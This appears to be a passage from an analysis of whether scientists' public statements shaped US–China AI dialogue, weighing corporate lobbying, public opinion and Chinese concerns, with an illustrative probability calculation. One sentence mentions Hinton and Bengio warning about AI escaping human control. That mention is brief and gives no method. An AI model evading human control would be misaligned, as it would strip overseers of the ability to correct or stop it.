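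**Company lobbying.** Altman met Trump in Dallas the week before the "hoax" posts, the Associated Press reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the meeting. He publicly asked for international coordination that weekend. But he and Amodei mainly wanted to slow AI development, which Trump rejected. Their proposal for a global agreement was also poorly received in China, NPR reported. Other companies took the opposite position. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a call from Trump on stage on 14 September and agreed with him that there was too much alarm about AI.

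Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and the midterm elections were approaching. That may help explain why Trump said in November that he didn't mind guardrails. Public opinion is a weaker explanation for a channel with Beijing, because voters were almost evenly split on whether to coordinate with other countries.

The main evidence that the scientists influenced the talks is that their concerns overlap with Washington's. The London signers wanted the US and China to cooperate against non-state actors, and Bessent named non-state actors as a risk to discuss. But national security officials used that term long before people worried about AI, and neither government's announcement of the dialogue credits the scientists.

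Their influence may have been indirect. Hinton and Bengio have warned for years about AI escaping human control, and those warnings may have shaped what company executives and voters said in September. The warnings may also have influenced Beijing. Xi brought up human control of AI at both autumn meetings, and Chinese scientists had been urging their leaders to take the danger seriously. If so, the scientists affected the talks mainly by persuading the Chinese government, and the American signatures mattered little.

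Several of these explanations are probably true, and the order of events can't separate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of talks was 0.60 without any statements from scientists and 0.66 with them, and that the statements never discouraged talks. The statements would then have made the difference in 0.06 ÷ 0.66, or about 9 percent, of the cases in which talks took place. If the chance without them had been only 0.20, the figure would be about 70 percent, but the public would have seen the same events between May and November.

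Testimony from the people involved would help more than a longer chronology. Beran worked on the formal side, so she could describe how an idea moved from unofficial meetings into negotiations. An American or Chinese official could likewise say who first proposed the incident channel and what the negotiators had read, but no such account seems to be public.
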